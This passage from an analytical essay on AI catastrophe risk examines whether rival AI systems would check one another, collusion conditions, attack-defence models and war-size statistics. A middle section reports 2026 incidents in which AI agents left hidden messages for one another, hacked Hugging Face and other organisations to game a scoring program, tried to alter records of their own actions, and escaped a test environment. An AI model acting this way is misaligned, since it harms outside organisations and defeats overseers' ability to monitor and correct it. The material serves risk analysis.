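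Davidson's strongest argument may be one that resembles Shulman's point that intermediate outcomes are unstable. Gradual disempowerment requires AI to stay slightly misaligned for many years, but millions of copies of such an AI could soon improve alignment, unless they were misaligned enough to sabotage the work and attempt an ordinary takeover. This makes slow disempowerment less likely without making intermediate outcomes more likely.

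Davidson then tried to make the best case for the other side and found it more convincing than he expected. In his version, about 20 leading companies compete, and customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant dangers. People adopt beliefs that justify what they are already doing, such as that AI has a right to replace humanity. Anyone who wants to compete has to use AI that takes more than 99% of the value for its own purposes. Nobody has to die, so leaders don't feel much urgency, and national rivalries prevent an agreement. He still considered changes this large unlikely, partly because older generations wouldn't die off and make room for new beliefs. His version also relies on misaligned AI, as he had said convincing versions do.

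### What could test the claim

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the share of GDP that goes to AI, counted separately from labour and capital, how many major business decisions AI makes, and how much popular content people still create. They also want to know how complex laws are becoming and whether elections still change what governments do. These measures would show how far AI has replaced people, but they wouldn't be enough to show whether people have lost influence, because a company whose AI makes every decision might serve its owners better than before.

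Wages could be especially misleading. In a simplified model in the paper, inspired by work of the economists Korinek and Suh, the share of tasks that only people can do falls to zero over a fixed period. Wages rise at first and then collapse shortly before full automation. People who can do the work AI still can't do become more valuable, until so few such tasks are left that too many workers compete for them. Rising wages would therefore fit both the hopeful forecast and the early part of this scenario.

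Pensioners in rich democracies don't work but have a lot of political influence, which is some evidence against a simple link between labour and power. But workers expect to become pensioners, and many support their parents' interests. If nobody worked, people wouldn't have these ties to workers to protect them.

A country that began to collect most of its revenue from AI companies would provide a more direct test. If Kulveit is right, its government would become less responsive to voters, as in many oil states, even if incomes rose. If voters there kept their influence for decades after most of them had stopped working, that would be strong evidence against his argument.

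## Dung's argument that rival AI systems would check one another

Critch and Kulveit see competition between AI systems as a danger to people, but Leonard Dung describes how it might save them, even if the systems are far more capable than people and many have the wrong goals. He was replying to three philosophers who had tried to calculate the chance that AI destroys humanity.

### Four survival stories

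*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity could survive, whereas most estimates of this risk start from what would have to go wrong.

| Story | Why humanity survives | Main difficulty, in their view |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | The science is too hard, so AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity | AI can help improve AI, and millions of human-level systems might be dangerous enough |
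| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans research into such powerful AI | Companies and countries are in a race, and the ban has to last |
| Alignment | Powerful AI has no goal that leads it to destroy humanity | AI and people compete for resources and control |
| Oversight | People can reliably detect and disable AI that has such a goal | Small risks add up over thousands of years |

Humanity is doomed only if all four stories fail. If a, b, c and d are the chances that each story comes true, given that the earlier ones have failed, then

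P(doom) = (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c)(1 − d)

If each of the four stories has a 50% chance, the risk of doom is 6.25%. At 10% each, the risk is about 66%, and at 90% each, it is 0.01%. Someone who rates all four equally would have to give each more than a 68% chance to bring the risk below 1%.

Cappelen and his co-authors use "doom" to mean extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts thousands of years, or a world in which people can no longer make meaningful choices. They don't count a world where AI systems govern but leave people mostly free in their private lives, although that would be a total outcome if it were permanent.

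### Dung's fifth story

Dung replied in a commentary, *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*. He imagines AI systems whose power grows without limit, so there is no plateau. Many of them are misaligned, and some have completely escaped human control, so alignment and normal oversight have failed too. Humanity survives only because many systems have similar power, and if one tried to take control, the others might stop it.

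He thinks this may resemble why no human has ever caused an existential catastrophe. No individual is able to, and a large group that wanted to kill or permanently suppress everyone else would find it hard to coordinate. One weakness in the comparison is that humans have reasons to hold back that a misaligned AI might lack. Most people want humanity to continue, and anyone who poisoned the world's air would have to breathe it too.

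*AI Survival Stories* does mention misaligned systems that fail to destroy humanity because they are stuck in a stable conflict, and treats this as an extreme case of oversight. Dung objects that people's estimates depend on the scenarios they have in mind. Someone who estimates the chance of oversight probably imagines engineers with monitoring tools and an off switch, not a standoff between machines. A fifth category for "everything else" wouldn't help, because people can't estimate the probability of scenarios they haven't thought of. The argument also seems fairly rare. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which catalogues arguments about AI risk, attributes to only one speaker the idea that competition prevents one AI from dominating.

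Leaving out a survival story makes the estimated risk too high. If rivalry would save humanity in 20% of the cases where the other four stories fail, the estimate of 6.25% falls to 5%, and the 66% estimate falls to 52%. Dung therefore treats the survival method's result as an upper bound on the risk. Listing ways that AI could destroy humanity gives a lower bound, because that list can also be incomplete. He recommends using both methods. If the lower bound exceeded the upper bound, at least one estimate must be wrong.

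In *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. His reply identifies a gap in a calculation, but he doesn't say how likely the fifth story is.

In their response, Cappelen and colleagues accept a multipolar story as a fifth possibility, but doubt that leaving it out makes much difference. They compare their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons to stay away. The list may be incomplete, but it will usually give a good estimate. They describe the new story as one in which aligned AI systems restrain misaligned ones, but Dung's version is more surprising because it could work even if none of the systems were aligned. His version depends on four conditions.

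### No bargain at human expense

Rival AI systems would check one another only if they didn't agree to take control together. Systems much cleverer than people might see that they would all gain more from dividing the world's resources than from fighting over them, and they might reach a reliable agreement that people couldn't join or even understand.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that this kind of collusion is far from inevitable. He listed conditions that make collusion easier or harder, and repeated them in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. The last column of the table applies these conditions to Dung's scenario.

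| Easier | Harder | In Dung's scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems | Depends on how many systems are near the top |
| The plot works without everyone | One defector can ruin it | The strongest few may be enough |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories, opposed goals | Goals may differ, but training may be similar |
| Free communication | Limited channels | Probably free |
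| Repeated dealings and visible actions | Single decisions, little visibility | Repeated dealings |
| All know that these conditions hold | They lack this knowledge | They probably know |

The factors in the first two rows can greatly affect whether a plot stays secret. Suppose each system in a plot has a 10% chance of exposing it. A plot that needs all 20 systems stays secret 12% of the time, but one that needs only five stays secret 59% of the time.

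Drexler wants a different arrangement from Dung's, in which some AI systems propose plans, others look for faults, and people choose between the plans and control what information each system gets. These conditions are design choices that people can make only while they are still in charge. Drexler gives good reason to think people could oversee untrustworthy AI, but much less reason to trust a balance among systems that have escaped human control.

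AI systems may also be bad at cooperating. Google DeepMind's *Solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative* (2026) argues that this is likely if developers train AI to solve tasks alone and to treat the rest of the world as fixed. If that applies to dealings between AI systems, they would find it harder both to conspire against people and to avoid wars with one another.

Rival states have made the kind of bargain that Dung's argument has to rule out. Around 1770 Russia was winning a war against the Ottoman Empire, and Austria feared that Russia would become too strong. Prussia wanted to avoid a war between Russia and Austria, so it promoted a plan for all three to take land from Poland. In this first partition, in 1772, Poland lost about 30% of its territory. Poland tried to recover by allying with Prussia in 1790 and adopting a new constitution in 1791, but Russia invaded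 the following year. Prussia did not help its ally and instead joined Russia in a second partition in 1793. The three powers divided the rest in 1795, and Poland did not become independent again until 1918.

Each power wanted to stop the others from getting too far ahead, and could do that by taking a share for itself. AI systems could treat human land, power stations and computer chips in the same way. If one system started to seize them, its rivals would have a reason to stop it, but also a reason to take some themselves.

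Rivalry can also protect a weaker state. In 1839 the European powers guaranteed Belgium's neutrality, partly because none of them wanted another to control it, and the guarantee held until Germany invaded in 1914. People would be better off if rival AI systems valued them as a neutral party, or needed something that only an intact human society could provide.

### Rivals of similar strength

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, modelled when the first powerful AI could defeat the second before it was ready. In the simplest version, the leader wins if

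attack time < lag + defence time

The lag is how far the second system is behind the first. If an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes three, a rival 15 days behind has its defence ready on day 18 and survives. A rival 60 days behind doesn't have its defence ready until day 63, after the attack.

By this test, even the short leads of 2025 could be dangerous. GPT-5 stayed ahead of other companies' models for 103 days, and a rival that far behind would lose to any attack that took less than 103 days to prepare. But this result rests on the assumption that a rival can't start defending itself until it is as capable as the leader was when the attack began. If progress is gradual, slightly weaker systems could start defending earlier and might already be protecting important networks.

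A leader could also use its head start to pull further ahead. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) argues that this works only if the leader can double its own capability in much less time than its rivals need to catch up. Training a new model commonly takes three to six months, according to the essay, so a lead of a few months would allow only one or two rounds of improvement. The essay leans weakly towards the view that no leader would run away from its rivals, but adds that an AI might find ways to learn new skills without training a successor.

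An AI that could win might still decide that an attack isn't worth the risk. Let V be the value it puts on winning, N the value of not attacking, and F the value of attacking and failing. It should attack if its chance of winning is greater than

(N − F) / (V − F)

If V is 100, N is 60 and F is 0, an AI needs a more than 60% chance of success for an attack to be worthwhile. If F is 55, so that failing is almost as good as never having tried, about 11% is enough. So rivals protect one another better if they reliably punish failed attacks. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that an AI is less likely to attack if it doesn't know whether it is the leader, since it might be better off preparing its own defence.

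Having more rivals helps here too. If attacks succeed or fail independently, an attacker with a 90% chance of disabling any one rival has only about a 14% chance of disabling all 19. That is well below the 60% in the first example, but still above the 11% in the second. If the rivals share a flaw, the chance could rise back to about 90%.

### A defence that works

Being equally strong would not protect rival AI systems from one another if attackers usually win. In computer security, which side has the advantage may depend on how much both sides invest. Suppose a network has 100 equally obvious flaws and an attacker finds one. The attack has a 99% chance of working if the defender has repaired one flaw, but a 5% chance if the defender has repaired 95. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little, and that attacking could well take less time than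 defending.

*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* is more optimistic about computer security, especially if defenders also have advanced AI, but it says a superintelligent attacker would probably still be very powerful. It argues that if most AI systems are aligned and defence is at least as strong as attack, they would probably keep a rogue system in check, much as societies do with criminals. This is an easier case than Dung's because it relies on systems whose goals include protecting people.

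An AI could kill huge numbers of people without defeating or even weakening any rival, for example by releasing a deadly virus. Rivals could threaten to retaliate, but this would deter the attacker only if the rivals cared about the victims and the attacker cared about the threat.

Even a good defence has to keep working. *AI Survival Stories* considers periods of thousands of years and argues that new abilities will sometimes give attackers a temporary advantage. A 0.1% yearly risk of collapse would compound to a 63% risk over 1,000 years. A balance that lasted only a few decades might still be useful if people used that time to align the systems or regain control of them.

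### Protection for people

The rival systems in Dung's scenario have a clear reason to protect themselves, but not necessarily to protect people. Carlsmith (2022) argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that many misaligned systems of similar power could cause an existential catastrophe while competing and cooperating with one another. He writes that what matters is whether humans "have been left out".

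Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein still think many systems are probably safer than one. Suppose each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned. A single ruling AI would then have a 10% chance of being on humanity's side, while in a large population about 10% of the systems would be. In their reply to Dung, Cappelen and colleagues describe a similar model in which the systems bargain peacefully and aligned ones get a share of the world's resources in proportion to their numbers. A guaranteed tenth of those resources is better for most people than a 10% chance of getting all of them, because even a small part could support a good life for everyone.

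They give three reasons why this might not work. The systems might fight instead of bargaining. Misaligned ones might be able to destroy humanity easily, even if aligned ones objected. And aligned systems might be weaker, because making them safe could reduce their abilities somewhat. Also, if developers all use the same training methods, the 10% may mean a 10% chance that nearly all the systems are aligned and a 90% chance that almost none are. In that case, a large population is hardly safer than a single AI.

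People might protect themselves through deterrence instead. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc (2025) criticises the claim that powerful AI would engage in destructive conflict with humanity, pointing out that countries often have conflicting goals without destroying each other. Cappelen and colleagues answer that countries deter one another because they can do comparable damage, and people may have no such threat against superintelligent AI. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* also points to other species, which have often reached stable arrangements despite conflicting aims. But the groups and species that survived are easier to study than those their rivals wiped out.

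*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* warns that a balance that protects people at first may stop protecting them, because more selfish systems could gradually outcompete the ones that help people. The essay also sees an advantage in having many systems, because if the first is badly aligned, developers can learn from it and do better with the next. This advantage is lost if nobody can switch off the earlier systems, so it fits a world where people still have oversight better than it fits Dung's scenario.

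### More rivals, more attackers

Every additional rival is also another possible attacker. If each of 20 actors independently has a 1% chance of starting a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Over ten years, that chance rises to about 87%. The actors could be AI systems or people who use AI as a weapon.

Whether 20 actors are more dangerous than one depends on how often the others can stop an attack. In the table, each actor has a 1% chance per year of attempting a takeover, and each rival has a 50% chance of stopping it. In the third column, the rivals always act independently. In the last column, one attempt in ten is unstoppable, for example because the rivals have made a bargain, share a flaw or have no defence against the weapon.

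| Actors | Yearly chance of at least one attempt | Yearly chance of a takeover, rivals independent | Yearly chance of a takeover, one attempt in ten unstoppable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 2% | 1% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 5% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.02% | 1% |
| 20 | 18% | almost 0% | 2% |

If rivals respond independently, adding actors soon makes a takeover very unlikely. If some attempts are unstoppable, the risk stays close to 1% with up to 10 actors, but with 20 it is twice as high as with one. Adding an actor lowers the risk of a takeover only if it reduces each attempt's chance of success by enough to outweigh the extra attempts. Going from 10 actors to 11 means 10% more attempts, so each attempt has to become at least 9% less likely to succeed to offset them.

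Smaller disasters increase in both cases, because 20 actors make about 20 attempts per century and rivals stop most of them. An attempt might end within minutes and hurt nobody, or it might kill millions of people before anyone could stop it. The fighting between AI systems could also do more damage than the original attack, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein worry that humanity could become a "civilian casualty" of such conflicts. If the damage varied this much but the fighting rarely got completely out of control, a balance between AI systems would produce disasters across a continuous range of severity, as expected under the hopeful argument.

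The attempts might not be independent either. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) conjectures that a single AI with a reason to seize power could destabilise a whole group. It also describes how people who fear that their opponents will use AI against them might try to get control of it first, so one attempt could provoke several more. But strong rivals could make attempts rarer, since an AI that wants to rule has little reason to start a fight it expects to lose. The prospect of losing wouldn't deter an attacker who only wants to cause harm, and there would probably be more such attackers if more people had powerful AI.

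## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 and other agent incidents of that year

Dung's rival systems are hypothetical, but in 2026 real AI agents broke into other organisations' computers without anyone telling them to. An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks on a computer by itself. The known cases were tiny compared with the disasters in earlier sections, but they provide some evidence on whether AI systems fail separately (step 3) and whether people learn from each failure (step 4).

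### What happened in July

In early July, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into a piece of software. The company wanted to see the models' full abilities, so it left off some of the safeguards its public products have. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work alone and without internet access.

Some of the agents found a way to leave messages for one another. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which three researchers, including Greenblatt, wrote after six days at OpenAI's offices. METR is a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The researchers counted about 1,200 agents that sent over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging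 Face.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible by mistake, so they looked for a way to fool the program that scored their work and searched Hugging Face for clues. The agents weren't trying to gain power over people. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and 93% of the tasks agents discussed were among those 198. Most of the agents already had the right answer but believed the program would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the program didn't check this, so the attack didn't help them.

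OpenAI's technical account reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private collections of code, and obtained access keys and some internal data. They also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research network. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it found no sign of tampering with the public models on its site. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed related to such tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

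Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself, largely with the help of its own AI, and published an account on 16 July. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, eight days after agents got into Hugging Face's servers. The next day OpenAI connected the two events and told Hugging Face whose agents they were.

OpenAI could have found out much earlier. An agent had left the first note for others on 12 May, during training, and an internal team saw an agent using the message board later that month. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test but advised that the test could continue. The agents' activity then crashed the service that held their messages. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the messages, and restarted the tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had a new message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several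 warnings that the company missed or didn't act on, and OpenAI agrees that it should have responded to some of them sooner.

### The other cases

At the end of July, Anthropic revealed that its models had also broken into three organisations (Mousicos, *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*, 2026). The break-ins happened during tests that went back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). A fourth case followed in September (Muncaster, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, 2026).

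OpenAI's agents had also entered an Australian government system, according to YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026). In November, Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* collected several cases, some involving consumer products. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* covered an OpenAI agent that wrote programs to spy on email.

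| Case | Harm | Delay | Response | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Australian government system | An agent read non-public files and wrote files to an internal server | Access in June, press reports in September | Australia began a forensic investigation | YAC News |
| Anthropic, four cases | Models entered outside organisations' systems | Up to three months for the first three | Anthropic disclosed the cases in July and September | Mousicos, Muncaster |
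| OpenAI, training run of 20 September | An agent left its test environment and reached an outside chatbot | Minutes to detect, two more hours to stop | OpenAI paused more of its training | IBTimes UK |
| Google's Gemini | Agents took part in an unsanctioned attempt to hack a nonprofit | Unclear | Unclear | Daily Caller News Foundation |
| Meta's Muse | It read an employee's private Signal messages | Unclear; employees noticed it themselves | Signal blocked screenshots; Meta called such cases isolated | Daily Caller News Foundation |
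| xAI's Grok Bot | 31 attempts to reach work accounts, none successful | Attempts went on for five days | A security firm published the case | Daily Caller News Foundation |
| OpenAI, email programs | None, because the agent never ran them | A few weeks until disclosure | OpenAI published the case on 18 November | Hindustan Times |

The total depends on what counts as an incident. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging that it had disclosed 27 losses of control to the public but more than 80 to investigators. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these were cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed attacks. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. Companies can easily leave out small cases, and no count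 includes the ones that nobody noticed. We therefore can't treat the sizes of the recorded incidents as a severity distribution.

### What a shared flaw does to the numbers

Counting the July attack as 700 separate failures would be misleading. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one unreleased research model, and nearly all the others were copies of the public model GPT-5.6 Sol. They had similar training, often had impossible tasks, and used the same message board. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and over 90% of them soon joined in. The agents also influenced one another, so the attack was partly a chain of failures like the one in Christiano's Part II.

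Only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents used the board, and some of those declined to take part in the attack, writing that it was unethical. Luck also helped limit the failure. A large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR doesn't know, and Hugging Face cut off access the next day.

The example of ten AI systems that each have a 10% chance of failing also shows how much depends on the reach of a flaw. Suppose this time that the systems can fail separately, but that all ten also share a flaw with a 5% chance of making them fail together. To keep each system's total risk at 10%, its chance of failing when the shared flaw causes no trouble has to be

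(0.10 − 0.05) / 0.95 ≈ 5.3%

The table adds a case where four developers run one, two, three and four of the systems respectively. Each developer has a 10% chance of a flaw that makes all of its own systems fail and no others. Every column averages one failed system.

| Systems that fail | All independent | One flaw shared by all ten | Flaws shared within each developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 55% | 66% |
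| 1 or 2 | 58% | 38% | 15% |
| 3 to 9 | 7% | 1.3% | 20% |
| All 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 5% | 1 in 10,000 |

When ten systems fail independently, each additional failure requires a separate chance event. Beyond one failure, each larger number is less likely than the last, so there can't be a second peak at ten. A flaw shared by all ten systems causes either no failures or ten. Shared causes therefore favour two peaks, while independence favours a continuum of severity as long as single failures differ greatly in size.

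The middle numbers are most common when flaws spread within a company but not beyond it. The July attack looked rather like that, since all the attacking agents came from OpenAI.

A shared flaw can also disable the systems that would have contained the damage. Hugging Face used its own AI to find and study the intrusion, and might have taken much longer if the same flaw had affected that AI. METR had a milder version of this problem. The agents' records were too long for people to read, so METR had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them, even though copies of that model had joined the attack. METR didn't notice any lies in the analysis but couldn't rule them out.

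### How alike AI systems are

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* (2020) that advanced AI systems would probably be very similar to one another, especially in how well aligned they are. Training a large model costs far more than running it, so a developer that trains one will run many copies, and competitors are likely to imitate whatever worked. If he is right, a world with thousands of AI systems may contain only a few distinct ones, and step 2 could hold while step 3 fails.

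The July attack supports Hubinger's point about copies. The evidence on systems from different companies is less clear. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) reports that agents using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised actions in security tests. METR also mentions reports that other companies' agents had set up improvised message boards. When California sued, OpenAI replied that every major AI lab had identified the same problem, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. That claim counts against step 3, because it suggests that common training methods produce common faults.

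However, systems with the same fault don't necessarily fail at the same time. Anthropic's break-ins and the attack on Hugging Face happened in separate tests, and there is no sign that one caused the other. A shared fault can cause many separate accidents if different events trigger it, but it could cause one very large accident if a single event, perhaps a software update that many companies install on the same day, reached every system at once.

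Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the ordinary mistakes of more than 350 models. In one set of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options on a four-option question, they would have agreed a third of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend and warned that it makes AI less useful for checking other AI.

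These results are a reason to doubt that models fail independently, but they come from exams. Some of the agreement may be due to badly written questions that mislead every good model. Agreement between pairs of models also doesn't measure how often all of them fail together, which matters most for a total outcome.

Researchers at Texas A&M University came closer to real accidents by recreating 108 reported AI agent incidents offline. They tested five current models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, according to HeadTopics' *本番DB削除、単位違いの送金……AIエージェントの“やらかし”108件の再現性をテスト*, an article in Japanese. The five repeated at most about 30% of the accidents. The researchers eventually reproduced 96 of the 108, but some required older models or a modified set-up.

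In 62 of the rebuilt cases, there was no attacker. The agents went wrong because of ordinary hazards, such as a test that used the same database as the real business, or a payment in the wrong unit. The study didn't measure how often the same hazard affects several models. But it suggests that failures can have a common cause outside the AI, because companies with quite different models may set up their computers in the same careless way.

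### Whether people corrected the problem

In his 2022 report on power-seeking AI, Carlsmith estimates how often correction would fail. Assuming that powerful AI is possible, that people have strong reasons to build it, and that safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones, he gives a 65% chance that misaligned systems do more than a trillion dollars of damage. If they do, he puts the chance that nearly all of humanity permanently loses power at 40%. In the other 60% of cases, something stops the failure first, and the disaster is huge but partial. These are personal estimates, not measurements.

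Carlsmith expects people to respond to early failures, but he is less sure that the response would be good enough if the technical problem is hard and competitors keep going. In 2026, companies did take concrete steps. OpenAI locked away the research model that had led the attack and paused some training of models it meant to release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic stopped its external cyber tests and paused some riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

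OpenAI also made AI monitoring compulsory in training and tests where models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The monitoring system reads a model's written reasoning and alerts staff to dangerous behaviour. OpenAI says the system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But the company had improved the system using lessons from that same incident, so this isn't an independent test.

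The first test on a new incident was only partly encouraging. On 20 September, an agent got out of its test environment despite the new security measures. California's complaint says that OpenAI detected the escape within minutes, which was much faster than in July, but that the run continued for another two hours. OpenAI had told staff to pause any activity that triggered its most severe alerts unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If the September alert was in that category, the response was far too slow.

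OpenAI then announced a much broader pause, which Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its limits in tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Dropping the release is probably the best evidence for step 4 in the record, since the company made a sacrifice before that model could harm customers.

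Outside checks were weaker. OpenAI invited METR in and gave it more data than first planned, but OpenAI also set the dates and could remove confidential details from the report. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty.

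California's lawsuit could have more effect. The state seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court treated 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would pay $200,000, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size. A court order to change how it tests models would matter much more. No court has ruled on the claims.

Incidents continued, but the later ones in the table did less damage than the July attack. The safeguards may have helped, companies may have started to report smaller cases, or the worst recent incidents may not have come out yet. The products from Meta and xAI are a reason not to be too optimistic, because they brought the problem from laboratory tests into people's private accounts. One owner told Grok Bot four times not to act on its own, and the next morning it tried every app it had ever been connected to.

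### What small incidents reveal about large ones

The attack on Hugging Face showed that hundreds of agents can work together against their instructions, and that a leading AI company can overlook the early signs for two months. It is much less clear how far such agents would go. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the outside researchers could look only at the main days of the attack. METR believes that a full investigation should cover whether the agents were willing to do worse and trace their behaviour to its causes in training. That could take months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

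Known incidents also overrepresent clumsy systems relative to careful ones. At least 20% of the agents METR studied expressed interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% succeeded in small trials. Their aim was to fool the scoring program rather than people, but a system that could do this well would be harder to catch. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of METR's investigators called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". An AI that waits until it can win, as in Yudkowsky's example, would leave no earlier incidents to record.

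Even with complete records, we could learn little about rare disasters from many small incidents. Suppose each incident independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe. The chance of no catastrophe in 80 incidents is 0.999⁸⁰, or about 92%. But at 80 incidents a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe within ten years is about 55%. Eighty incidents without a catastrophe wouldn't rule out even a 3% risk per incident, because at that risk the same result would still occur about 9% of the time.

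The risk per incident will also change as companies give agents more to do. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, warned in November that failures like these could easily happen in financial markets, Hindustan Times reported. The agents in July were working towards a better test score, and the worst they did was steal data. The same persistence in an agent that trades shares or runs a power station could do far more damage, even if it were no cleverer.

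## The sizes of past wars

The agent incidents of 2026 were small and recent, so we can learn little from them about how powerful rivals behave over a century or two. Wars between states provide a much longer record. States differ in strength, but no government rules over them and no state has conquered all the others, so step 2 of the argument describes them fairly well. They have fought wars that killed a thousand soldiers and wars that killed millions.

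War also shows how a world of many actors can produce mid-sized disasters. Some wars stay on one border, while others draw in allies and then stop. In a University of Colorado Boulder press release (2018), Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist there, says that people shape particular wars, but that the spread of power across many states "moderates the impact that individuals or coalitions can have" on the long-term pattern.

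### Richardson's law

The English physicist Lewis Fry Richardson collected figures on what he called deadly quarrels, from murders to world wars. He claimed that the wars of 1820 to 1945 started at random, so the chance of a new war was the same every year, however long it had been since the last one. He also claimed that their sizes followed a power law, which means that each tenfold increase in size makes wars rarer by the same factor, and no size is typical.

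*The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations* points out that under such a law, common small wars and rare catastrophic ones have no basic statistical difference, because one formula covers both. *Explaining conflict violence in terms of conflict actor dynamics* reports that the same rough pattern appears in protests, insurgencies and terrorist attacks, although researchers know much less about how it varies within a single conflict.

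Richardson's data and methods were crude by modern standards. Clauset returned to the subject in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018) to test whether the relative calm since 1945 was a real change or due to chance. He explained the test more fully in a later chapter, *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019). He used the Correlates of War database, which lists 95 interstate wars that began between 1823 and 2003. Each killed at least 1,000 people in battle, and the largest, the Second World War, killed 16,634,907 by this count.

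Clauset found that a power law fits best above a threshold of 7,061 battle deaths, and 51 of the 95 wars were above it. He estimated the law's exponent, α, which controls how quickly wars become rarer as they get larger, at 1.53 ± 0.07. He then simulated many sets of wars from this law and measured how far each set deviated from the curve. About 78% deviated more than the real wars did, so the law fits the real wars well. The same kind of test on the gaps between wars gave 13%, a weaker result but not weak enough to reject random timing. A new war began every 1.91 years on average, and the longest gap was 18 years.

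The database has a serious gap in its early decades. It includes only 23 states in 1816, nearly all of them European, while another database with looser criteria includes 135. Anyone who uses it to compare the 19th and 20th centuries may therefore be comparing wars within Europe with wars across the whole world.

### Whether peace since 1945 was luck

Clauset called a war large if it was in the deadliest quarter of wars, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. There were 19 large wars from 1823 to 1939, or about one every six years, but only five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 13 years. This drop could be due to chance. Clauset simulated alternative histories by keeping the real starting dates and giving each war a size drawn at random from the whole list. In 62% of these histories, there was a period at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1939. A period comparable to the violent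 one from 1914 to 1939, which had ten large wars, appeared in 11%.

He calculates that the calm would have to last about another hundred years before luck became an implausible explanation. If there had been no large wars at all after 2003, that date would come only a few decades sooner.

According to step 4 of the argument, societies learn from each disaster. States responded to the Second World War, the deadliest war in history, with the United Nations, new alliances, much more trade and, less deliberately, nuclear deterrence. These efforts may well have worked. Clauset accepts that there is other evidence for a trend towards peace, and his test rules out only a dramatic change. But large wars are so rare that even a real improvement could take more than a century to show up in the figures. If AI disasters varied this much in size, people who hope to learn from them would face the same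 problem.

Much of the public argument about the decline of war depends on whether to divide deaths by world population. The psychologist Steven Pinker does so, which makes old wars look larger and recent ones smaller. Clauset objects that doubling Canada's population wouldn't make a war in Yemen any deadlier. His objection seems right for predicting the number of deaths in the next war, but the share of humanity killed matters more for judging how close a war came to killing everyone.

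### The chance of a much larger war

For wars above the threshold, the chance that a war kills at least x people is

P(X ≥ x) = (x / x_min)^−(α − 1)

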